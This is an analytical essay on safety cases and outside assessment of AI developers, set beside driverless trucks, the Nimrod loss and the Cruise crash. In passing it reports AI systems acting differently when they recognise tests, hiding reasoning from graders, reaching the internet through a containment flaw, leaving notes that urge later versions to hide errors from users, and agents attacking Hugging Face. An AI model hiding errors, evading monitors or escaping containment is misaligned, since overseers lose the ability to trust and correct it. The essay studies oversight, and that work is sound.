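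Nobody could confirm such a small probability by testing, so a number would not settle the matter. By the rule used earlier for fatal crashes, showing that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million would take 30 million years of operation without one. The claim has to rest on an argument about what the model can do and what would stop it, and readers need to be able to examine that argument.

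The evaluation organisation METR received additional non-public material from Anthropic but still concluded, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support its claim about those risks. An ordinary reader can follow the published reasoning and see that a well-informed reviewer rejected it, but can't examine everything the reviewer saw.

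thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. Anthropic has since given others a larger part. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and has had to approve the reviewers, as Anthropic notes in its record of changes. The newest version of the policy that is publicly available, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has separate sections on redactions and external review.

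### Google DeepMind's safety case reviews

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack. When a model the company plans to release reaches a threshold, the company conducts a safety case review. The review is meant to show that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

Google DeepMind has several internal bodies that can examine its plans, and it has named some of them. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council review and approve the response. The members of these bodies work for Google, as Aurora's reviewers work for Aurora.

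Google DeepMind's 2025 model reports mainly gave the results of capability tests and compared them with the thresholds. A reader can work out from these whether a safety case review was due. If a model is well below every threshold, the test results make up most of the argument, so the reader can see a good deal of it. If the model has reached a threshold, the argument has to be about safeguards, and the reader would need to see the review itself to judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

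### Why "percent complete" suits a truck route better

Aurora's percentages applied to a single route in daylight and clear weather, so the list of things that could go wrong was long but had some limits.

A general-purpose AI model has no comparable route. Its users write software with it, ask it for medical advice and connect it to their own systems in ways its developer never hears about. Buhl and colleagues therefore describe the setting by who can use the model and how, for example "anyone with a free online account", rather than trying to list every use. A developer can still narrow the setting by limiting who gets the model or what tools it can use, but within those limits people can ask it for anything.

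A developer can avoid this problem by arguing that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe however people use it. Safety specialists call this an inability argument, and Buhl and colleagues use one in their sketch. The developer chooses a set of dangerous capabilities and presents test results to show that the model lacks them.

An inability argument can fail suddenly, and a percentage would represent that badly. Suppose a developer has closed all 40 of its claims that its model can't help with particular steps in making a biological weapon. Then a new version turns out to be good at the hardest step. Counting claims would put the safety case at 39/40 complete, but the developer has lost its reason for thinking the model is too weak. It needs a different argument, perhaps that its safeguards would stop anyone from getting that help. Nobody knows in advance how many claims the new argument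 will need, so there is no total to calculate a percentage from.

Models also change much faster than trucks. Aurora took about two years to go from 44 percent to 100. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had developed and rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, and it hoped to produce later versions by putting the same underlying model through more reinforcement learning. If OpenAI published a percentage every six months, as PlusAI does, it could develop and replace several models between updates.

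Aurora changes its software too, but the highway and the physics of braking stay the same, so much of the old evidence still applies. Developers have a harder time knowing which evidence still applies after a model has had more training. Buhl and colleagues suggest building a margin into the safety case. Their sketch allows for a year of better prompts and tools, and for some further training, before the developer has to prepare a new one. A wider margin makes the case last longer, but the developer has to show that the model would be safe even if it became considerably more capable.

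An AI model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which is another difficulty that truck developers don't have. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking how often this happens and setting limits beyond which work has to stop.

Clean test results are much weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise the tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 percent of real tasks, and its developer gives it 1,000 test tasks. If the model can't tell that these are tests, the chance that it behaves well in all of them is 0.99 to the 1,000th power, or about one in 23,000, so a clean result would be strong evidence that it misbehaves less often than that. If it instead recognises 990 of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other ten can reveal misbehaviour, and it has about a 90 percent chance of behaving well in all ten, even though the developer has still completed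 all 1,000 tests.

Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, since it sometimes writes that a task looks like one. This works only as long as the model keeps writing down what it is considering. If a grader penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing the plan down. OpenAI's guidelines therefore bar automated graders from seeing the reasoning.

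A developer could still report progress on particular steps, such as completing every required review for a training run. That would be useful as long as nobody took it as a measure of how safe the model is.

### Whether the method transfers

Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that frontier AI developers should write safety cases, mainly because an explicit argument exposes gaps in a developer's reasoning to the developer and to outsiders. Under a company policy, a model might count as safe to release if it scores below a threshold. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why that threshold is low enough, and others can then dispute the explanation.

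They also like the method's flexibility. If a regulator had fixed particular tests in 2024, many would have been outdated two years later, whereas a developer writing a safety case can choose the methods that suit its newest model. But they acknowledge that the methods are at an early stage, that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and that few people are equipped to review safety cases.

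Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late, by assessing whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour in tests. Aircraft engineers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but the engine is safe because of hundreds of design decisions made long before that test. A safety case is supposed to record those decisions from the start.

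They also argue that the AI researchers undermine their own justification. One reason for using safety cases in AI is their long history in nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers leave out the techniques used there, that history doesn't support what they are doing. This is a strong objection to relying on the reputation of safety cases, but a weaker one to Buhl and colleagues' other argument, because writing down the reasoning can reveal a gap even if the document wouldn't satisfy an aviation engineer.

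The critique applies only partly to OpenAI's recent documents. The September guidelines apply before and during training and cover one design decision, the choice of training tasks, but they are limited to reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a safety case by stage, such as writing a separate one for the first phase of training, because a choice made in one stage can create a danger in another. The November post puts the stages into one sequence, but OpenAI would have to show that a single argument runs through them all.

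The critique has some support from inside the industry. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before resigning, wrote that as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague there with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. thezvi quotes his essay in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that the core of this criticism was correct.

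Hiring such people would help with dissents, incident investigations and record keeping, but it wouldn't close the largest gap. Nobody can yet explain why a trained model behaves as it does in the way an aircraft engineer can calculate why a fan blade survives a bird strike, and Robinson himself calls alignment an unsolved scientific problem. Until that changes, AI developers will have to rely more on testing the finished model than Feakins and colleagues would like.

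### What needs to stay secret

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of a safety case private. Anthropic says it redacts its public roadmap partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can all read the full version. This is a modest safeguard, because many people could notice if the public version were misleading.

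Some details that a safety case might include would clearly help an attacker, such as a technique that still gets past the model's safeguards, the kinds of misuse that monitors often miss, or the questions experts use to test for knowledge of biological weapons. The exact time allowed for answering an alert could also help, because an attacker would know how long an intrusion might continue before the run paused.

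Another reason for caution is that a detailed public description of a test could make the test easier for a later model to recognise, because developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet.

Disclosing a weakness often stops being dangerous once it is fixed. The DNS error that let a model reach the internet in September would have been useful to an attacker while it was open. After OpenAI fixed it, the company could describe it publicly, and outsiders learned something about how containment fails. Developers could likewise keep dissents private while the weaknesses they describe exist, then release them after fixing the problems or retiring the model.

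Other details would be of almost no use to an attacker. A developer could publish its main claims and say how many are open, which version of the model they cover and what level of risk it considers acceptable. OpenAI could report how many training runs its leaders reviewed in a year, how many they vetoed and how often a dissent led to a change. It could also report the share of urgent alerts that staff answered in time without revealing the time limit. Rivals might learn a little about the pace of its work from these figures, but that is a commercial disadvantage, not a security risk.

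Readers could judge redactions more fairly if companies marked each one with its reason. A company that redacts how a monitor works may well be protecting the public. If it redacts a training method, it may mainly be protecting itself, and readers can reasonably ask whether an outside reviewer has seen the redacted text.

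## What outside assessors can add

An outside assessor can examine evidence that a company keeps from the public and report whether it supports the company's claims. A favourable report is strong evidence for those claims if the assessor saw the whole safety case and was free to publish any criticism, but readers learn little beyond the company's own account if the company chose the documents and approved the text.

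### Judging the assessor

Money is the most familiar threat to independence, because an assessor who wants another contract has a reason to judge the client leniently. But a company can also influence an assessor without paying it. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, AI companies give it access to their models and credit for using them, and some of that credit goes into METR's own research. A company that disliked a METR report could offer less access or credit the next time.

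An assessor also needs enough time. The three outside researchers who investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

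Few assessors examine every claim in a safety case, and confirming some of the claims does not show that the whole system is safe. Readers therefore have to check which claims the assessors tested.

Readers should also find out who controlled publication. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Most outside assessors can also only advise. Unlike a regulator, which can refuse a permit, a nonprofit that finds a serious problem usually has to hope that the company or the public will act.

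*Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, recommends publishing this kind of context with every audit. Its template covers the auditor's identity, the audit's scope and methods, the auditor's access, the integrity of the process and how the results were reviewed. An assessor with good terms can still do poor work. The independent assessor of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, did its job badly.

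### Assessing a driverless truck

UL 4600, the voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires an independent assessment of the safety case. In safety engineering, "independent" usually means outside the development team, so the assessor can work for the same company. A company that says it follows UL 4600 may mean that an outside firm examined its safety case, that its own staff did, or only that it used the standard's list of subjects, and Texas doesn't ask companies to specify which.

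An audit may also cover a company's processes rather than its safety case. Auditors often check, for example, whether engineers follow the test procedure and record hazards properly. This is useful evidence, and Aurora's framework can use it to support claims about the company itself. But a developer whose truck can't brake after its main controller fails could still pass such an audit if its staff had recorded the failure correctly. If Waymo, Aurora or Kodiak cites an audit, readers should check which claims the auditor tested and which operating domain and software version the audit covered.

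Kodiak has publicised an outside score for its driving. *Kodiak's self-driving trucks achieve top score in Nauto driver safety evaluation* (Awan, 2025) reports that Nauto, which sells driver monitoring technology to truck fleets, gave Kodiak's system 98 out of 100 on its VERA scale. Fleets with Nauto's equipment averaged 78, and those without it averaged 63. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called VERA a "true apples-to-apples metric" for comparing fleets.

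VERA rates driving behaviour. Kodiak's system scored 100 for inattentive driving, high-risk driving and traffic violations, and 95 for aggressive driving. A computer doesn't look at a phone or get drowsy, so a perfect score for attention was close to guaranteed. Its overall score tied for first among more than 1,000 fleets. People drove all the others, so at least one fleet of human drivers scored just as well.

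The score is decent evidence that Kodiak's trucks drive smoothly and legally on an ordinary day. But a driverless safety case mostly has to establish that the truck stays safe when a sensor fails, a tyre bursts or it meets something its developers never considered. A fleet could score 98 without backup brakes. Burnette fairly described Nauto's evaluation as a supplement to Kodiak's internal analyses. Nauto has a partnership with Kodiak and an interest in promoting its own scale, though neither makes the score wrong.

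### What California's permits show

California's motor vehicle department is in a much stronger position than Nauto because it can demand evidence and refuse a permit. The rules it approved on 28 April 2026 require a company to show the department the safety case and test mileage described earlier.

California issues permits in three phases: testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment without one (Kodiak AI, 2026). The permit Kodiak received on 13 August is for the first phase and requires a safety driver behind the wheel. It does not show that the state has accepted a safety case for trucks with no driver, though a headline about California approving driverless trucks could easily give that impression.

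A permit for the last phase would be much better evidence, because a body that the company didn't choose would have examined the argument and could have said no. But the public doesn't automatically see the safety case, and a reader who learns only that the department granted the permit can't tell whether it accepted the case at once or sent it back four times over the braking evidence. The department could provide much of that missing information by publishing a short statement of its reasons, without exposing the company's designs.

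### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published some of the most detailed outside reviews of an AI developer's safety argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic about the risk of sabotage by two models that preceded Claude Opus 4.6, where sabotage means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

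METR's next review was more critical. It covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models pose a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

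The lowest answer on the employee survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answers as 16 who each put it at 1 percent, so the survey couldn't show that the chance was very low, however many employees agreed. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 percent.

Five of the 16 participants had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the others, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which no public reader could have discovered. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

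METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could carry out all the experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, and that this might speed up progress enough to be dangerous.

Yet METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and nobody had credibly reported the model doing so after months of public use. So METR judged the claim probably true but the published evidence for it inadequate. A completion percentage can't show that difference. A developer would count the claim as closed, although confidence in it depended on evidence from outside the safety case.

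METR's review took two months, from receiving the material on 6 March 2026 to publishing its findings on 8 May (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the claim nor the review covered. METR was also checking an argument that Anthropic had written. Doing so is quicker than investigating from scratch but less likely to uncover a danger that the developer left out.

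### The effect of a veto

Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from the May review and to veto its publication, but did neither. Even so, a company's right to veto can make even the favourable reviews it allows to be published weaker evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a safety argument is sound, and that an assessor would approve 95 percent of sound arguments and 30 percent of unsound ones. An approval should raise the reader's estimate to 93 percent. Now suppose that the company hires three such assessors, who judge independently, and publishes only the approvals. An unsound argument would get at least one approval about 66 percent of the time. If the reader sees an approval and doesn't know whether the company withheld any reviews, the estimate should rise only to 86 percent.

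Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, from start to finish, that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people would have asked what happened to it.

METR wanted future agreements to limit companies' control over its publications to redactions, and it has since obtained such terms from Anthropic. Six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block their publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

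These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers, and METR is the only assessor in it. Assessors in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A reader who sees that outsiders assessed an Anthropic model should find out which tier they were in.

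### Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The most fully described agreement is with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for "subversion", where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

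Apollo will assess four claims, which thezvi takes from the announcements:

- OpenAI's training gave models no incentive for subversion.
- Models don't resort to subversion even when testers try hard to provoke it.
- No model has tried subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using it.
- If a model reasoned its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

To test the claim about training, Apollo can look for cases where a model got a higher reward for hiding a mistake than for admitting it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training that advised future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will get training records and intermediate versions of models, so it can look for when such behavior began.

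The claims about testing and internal use both depend on the claim about detectability. If a model can plan subversion without leaving any sign in its written reasoning, finding no sign of subversion in 10,000 internal tasks is weak evidence that none took place. If Apollo rejects the claim about detectability, readers should put much less weight on clean results for the other two claims.

Apollo has promised two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Both are to describe the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions that Apollo couldn't assess. Listing those questions is valuable because readers might otherwise assume that Apollo had examined everything and found no problems.

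OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule will be hard to apply because a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential. For example, if a training method taught a model to lie, OpenAI could have a legitimate commercial reason to keep the method secret. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, so it could at least report that the missing passage was important.

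The terms are stricter for conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If the system's records show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no records and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

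Such a rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem would have to let the company know before talking to Apollo, and many would probably stay silent.

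### The other three agreements

| Assessor | What it will assess | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | One training run; OpenAI and METR have not settled the scope of a planned second assessment, of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
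| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to find and fix faults in training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

METR can set its own priorities within its training run, so it could find a failure that OpenAI never thought to ask about. Transluce's work matters because any safety case that relies on OpenAI's alignment tests is weaker if those tests are poor, whatever their results. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, that would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

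Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's, and thezvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it still mostly helps OpenAI with development.

### The argument over "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to bring in evaluators with employee-level access, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry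 it won't be enough*, 2026).

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar objections. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three may resent OpenAI, but they know better than most people what an employee there can see.

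The assessors' own standards support the critics. In late September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It reasoned that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, METR proposed in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

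OpenAI replies that it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools. It says that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. The assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. OpenAI also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed with the US government in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

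The agreements are not what Altman promised, as critics say, but they could still produce important findings because Apollo and METR will be able to examine training. Outsiders have usually seen only the finished model. Training records matter more than Slack messages for assessing Apollo's claim about training incentives.

Slack and open conversation matter more for judging whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a question none of the four has agreed to answer. Suppose a team member writes a dissent, as OpenAI's training guidelines require, and a manager presses them to soften it. The final document would look normal, and an assessor would be far more likely to learn about the pressure from a message or a chat over lunch.

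OpenAI could largely set these terms because it entered the agreements voluntarily. An Illinois bill, SB 315, would require audits from 2028. A legal duty would make it harder for a developer to drop outside assessment after a bad report, but the public could still learn very little from the audits if developers controlled what the auditors saw and published.

### Vouching for secret evidence

An assessor can help readers judge a claim even when the evidence must stay secret. The developer gives the assessor both the full text and the public version. The assessor checks whether the secret evidence supports the claim, whether the public version is misleading without it, and whether the developer's reasons for secrecy are genuine. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts for its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, and its 2026 review discusses the redactions in the public version.

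Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that assessors also need to keep some test questions secret from the developer. Otherwise the developer could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model would pass without being any safer. Readers may therefore be unable to see either the developer's evidence or the assessor's test.

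In this arrangement, readers trust the assessor in place of the developer. That is usually an improvement, especially if the assessor has criticised the same developer before, as METR has. But readers lose the chance to catch the assessor's mistakes. METR found the missing survey answer because it could check the evidence behind Anthropic's summary, and nobody can check METR's work in the same way if Anthropic redacts METR's evidence.

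A company's redactions can remove important evidence from an outside assessor's report, as happened with METR's report of 5 November 2026. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

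Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too, increasing the danger METR was warning about (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

The argument about other developers is reasonable, but the redaction seriously limits what readers can check. They know that METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration, but not whether it overlooked one. METR's researchers also disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News, and outsiders can't judge who had the better argument. Anthropic could partly address this by showing the redacted analysis to a second assessor with no ties to METR, who could then say publicly whether the conclusions follow from it.

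## What accident inquiries found behind reported safety work

After a serious accident, investigators can often obtain a company's private records and compare them with what it told others. Inquiries into the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006 and a robotaxi crash in San Francisco in 2023 both found that outsiders had received an account that left out the most important fact.

The British defence secretary commissioned the first inquiry from the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who published it as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that it had no statutory powers. The inquiry team worked in Ministry of Defence premises, with some staff on loan from the ministry, but Pennington thought Haddon-Cave's willingness to name people left no doubt about the inquiry's independence. The law firm Quinn Emanuel conducted the second inquiry, into the robotaxi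 company Cruise, on behalf of Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Neither inquiry could compel anyone to hand over documents, but both obtained internal records that outsiders would not normally see.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's review, concludes that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot-air pipe in the lower fuselage. The compartment had no fire-extinguishing system, and the crew could not reach it.

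The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before the aircraft was lost. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work from 2001, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. In his view, the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying.

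The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were weaker evidence of safety than they sound, because the aircraft had changed during that time. The manufacturer fitted the original hot-air pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The combination of these features, which probably caused the fire, was therefore only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began. The RAF had also been flying the Nimrods harder since the late 1990s, and the aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s.

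The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, might have pointed some of this out. According to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), none of them had any part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

### A "completed" case with open hazards

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards (things that could cause an accident) "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air pipe, was in both. For many of the unresolved hazards, BAE Systems had only vaguely recommended further work.

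At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. If it had published a completion percentage based on closed hazards, the figure would have been 60 percent. Haddon-Cave later told a conference of nuclear engineers that the customer had accepted the safety case as complete during a PowerPoint session.

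BAE Systems accepted full responsibility and apologised after the review came out. Its statement, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, admits failings in how it applied its internal procedures. That is milder than Haddon-Cave's finding that the company deliberately kept the scale of the problem from its customer.

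The project team could have protected itself by reading BAE Systems' reports carefully, but it didn't. It had also put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without enough supervision.

### How the fatal hazard became "Tolerable"

The project team then had to deal with the hazards BAE Systems had left unresolved. It classed H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it "plainly was not". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable". He thought it should have had a higher grade, which would have led to further action.

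Engineers commonly classify a risk by combining how bad the accident would be with how likely it is. If they judge an accident unlikely enough, even the loss of an aircraft and its crew can count as tolerable. The judgement about likelihood therefore needs particularly good evidence, but Haddon-Cave called the basis for the team's judgement inadequate, flawed and unrealistic.

After the new classification, fuel could still reach the hot pipe, and the compartment still had no fire suppression. But a completion percentage that counted classified hazards as finished would have risen when H73 was classified, and could have reached 100 percent. To interpret that 100 percent, a reader would need to know how many items the developer closed by fixing the problem and how many by accepting the risk, which Aurora's Safety Review Board can do.

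In November 2004, before the project team had finished the safety case, part of the same hot-air system burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call".

### The adviser who signed without reading

The review's findings about QinetiQ are among the most useful for anyone who relies on an outside assessor. QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

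An adviser's signature on a safety case they haven't read is no evidence that the case is sound, and it can do harm by leading other people to relax their own checks. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, said that people had assumed they could relax once they had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturer. A manufacturer, a customer and an adviser were all apparently checking the Nimrod's safety case, but the customer had not read the reports carefully and the adviser had not read them at all.

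The customer was also under pressure to save money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a goal of cutting the output costs of the ministry's logistics organisation by 20 percent between 2000 and 2005/06. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004, people who wanted promotion had to be on top of their budgets, where they had once needed to be on top of airworthiness. An adviser who reopened 40 percent of the hazards would have caused the customer delay and expense.

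Similar problems had come up on the railways a few years earlier. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, investigated the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paperwork when they should have been checking what was actually happening, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to write its safety cases in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted safety cases renamed "Risk Cases" so that authors would stop assuming the aircraft was safe. He passed on advice from safety researchers at the University of York that an author should argue that the risks are under control and say where work remains. Because such a document would have to list the unfinished work, a reader would learn more from it than from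 a statement that the aircraft is safe.

The government created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying. The authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, written several years later, reports that safety cases were still too often just stores of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claims. Feakins and colleagues found the same gap in the AI template they criticised.

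### What the Cruise car did

Cruise made confident public claims before its crash. In April 2023 it reported that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had been in 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions. In July it ran newspaper advertisements headlined "Humans are terrible drivers".

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car with nobody inside, which also hit her. Cruise describes the second impact as unavoidable. The car then misclassified the collision as a side impact, although she was in front of it, and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her along.

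Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. It is also a way to reach the "minimal risk condition" that Texas asks companies to vouch for in a signed statement. The Cruise car did reach a stable stop, but only after dragging a person underneath it. The claim that a car pulls over safely after a collision therefore depends on a second claim, that the car can tell when someone is in the way or trapped. If a safety case left out the second claim, its completion percentage would not reveal the omission.

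Cruise's figures for its first million miles could not have settled the matter, because they compared how often cars collided and the car's worst mistake came after the collision. By the 3/n rule, a million miles without a similar mistake would also have been consistent with a rate of up to three such mistakes per million miles.

One crash doesn't disprove a claim about average collision rates. Cruise's cars could have had fewer collisions than human drivers and still have handled this one badly. But the crash does show that a low collision rate is not enough to establish that a vehicle is safe.

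### What Cruise told regulators and reporters

Before Cruise met state officials the day after the accident, more than 100 of its employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers later compared what Cruise knew with what it told people.

| Audience | What Cruise provided | What Cruise left out |
|---|---|---|
| Government officials, in meetings | A video that Cruise meant to play in full, though connection problems sometimes prevented this | Any spoken mention of the dragging |
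| Reporters | A shortened video | The dragging |
| The federal vehicle safety regulator, in writing | Early reports on the crash | The dragging |

Cruise's staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself" in the meetings, according to Fortune (2024). When the connection failed, they sent the video in the following weeks. But two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss, *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* reported (Insurance Journal, 2024). An official who saw a pedestrian hit by two cars might not notice what the second car did several seconds later, especially if nobody mentioned it.

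The Nimrod handover had gone wrong in a similar way. BAE Systems had produced detailed reports, but at the meetings it gave its customer a misleading impression of them. People can be given a document or a video and still not know the most important thing in it. Haddon-Cave recommended asking questions such as "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?" In the Cruise meetings, asking "What did the car do after it hit her?" would have been enough to bring out the missing information.

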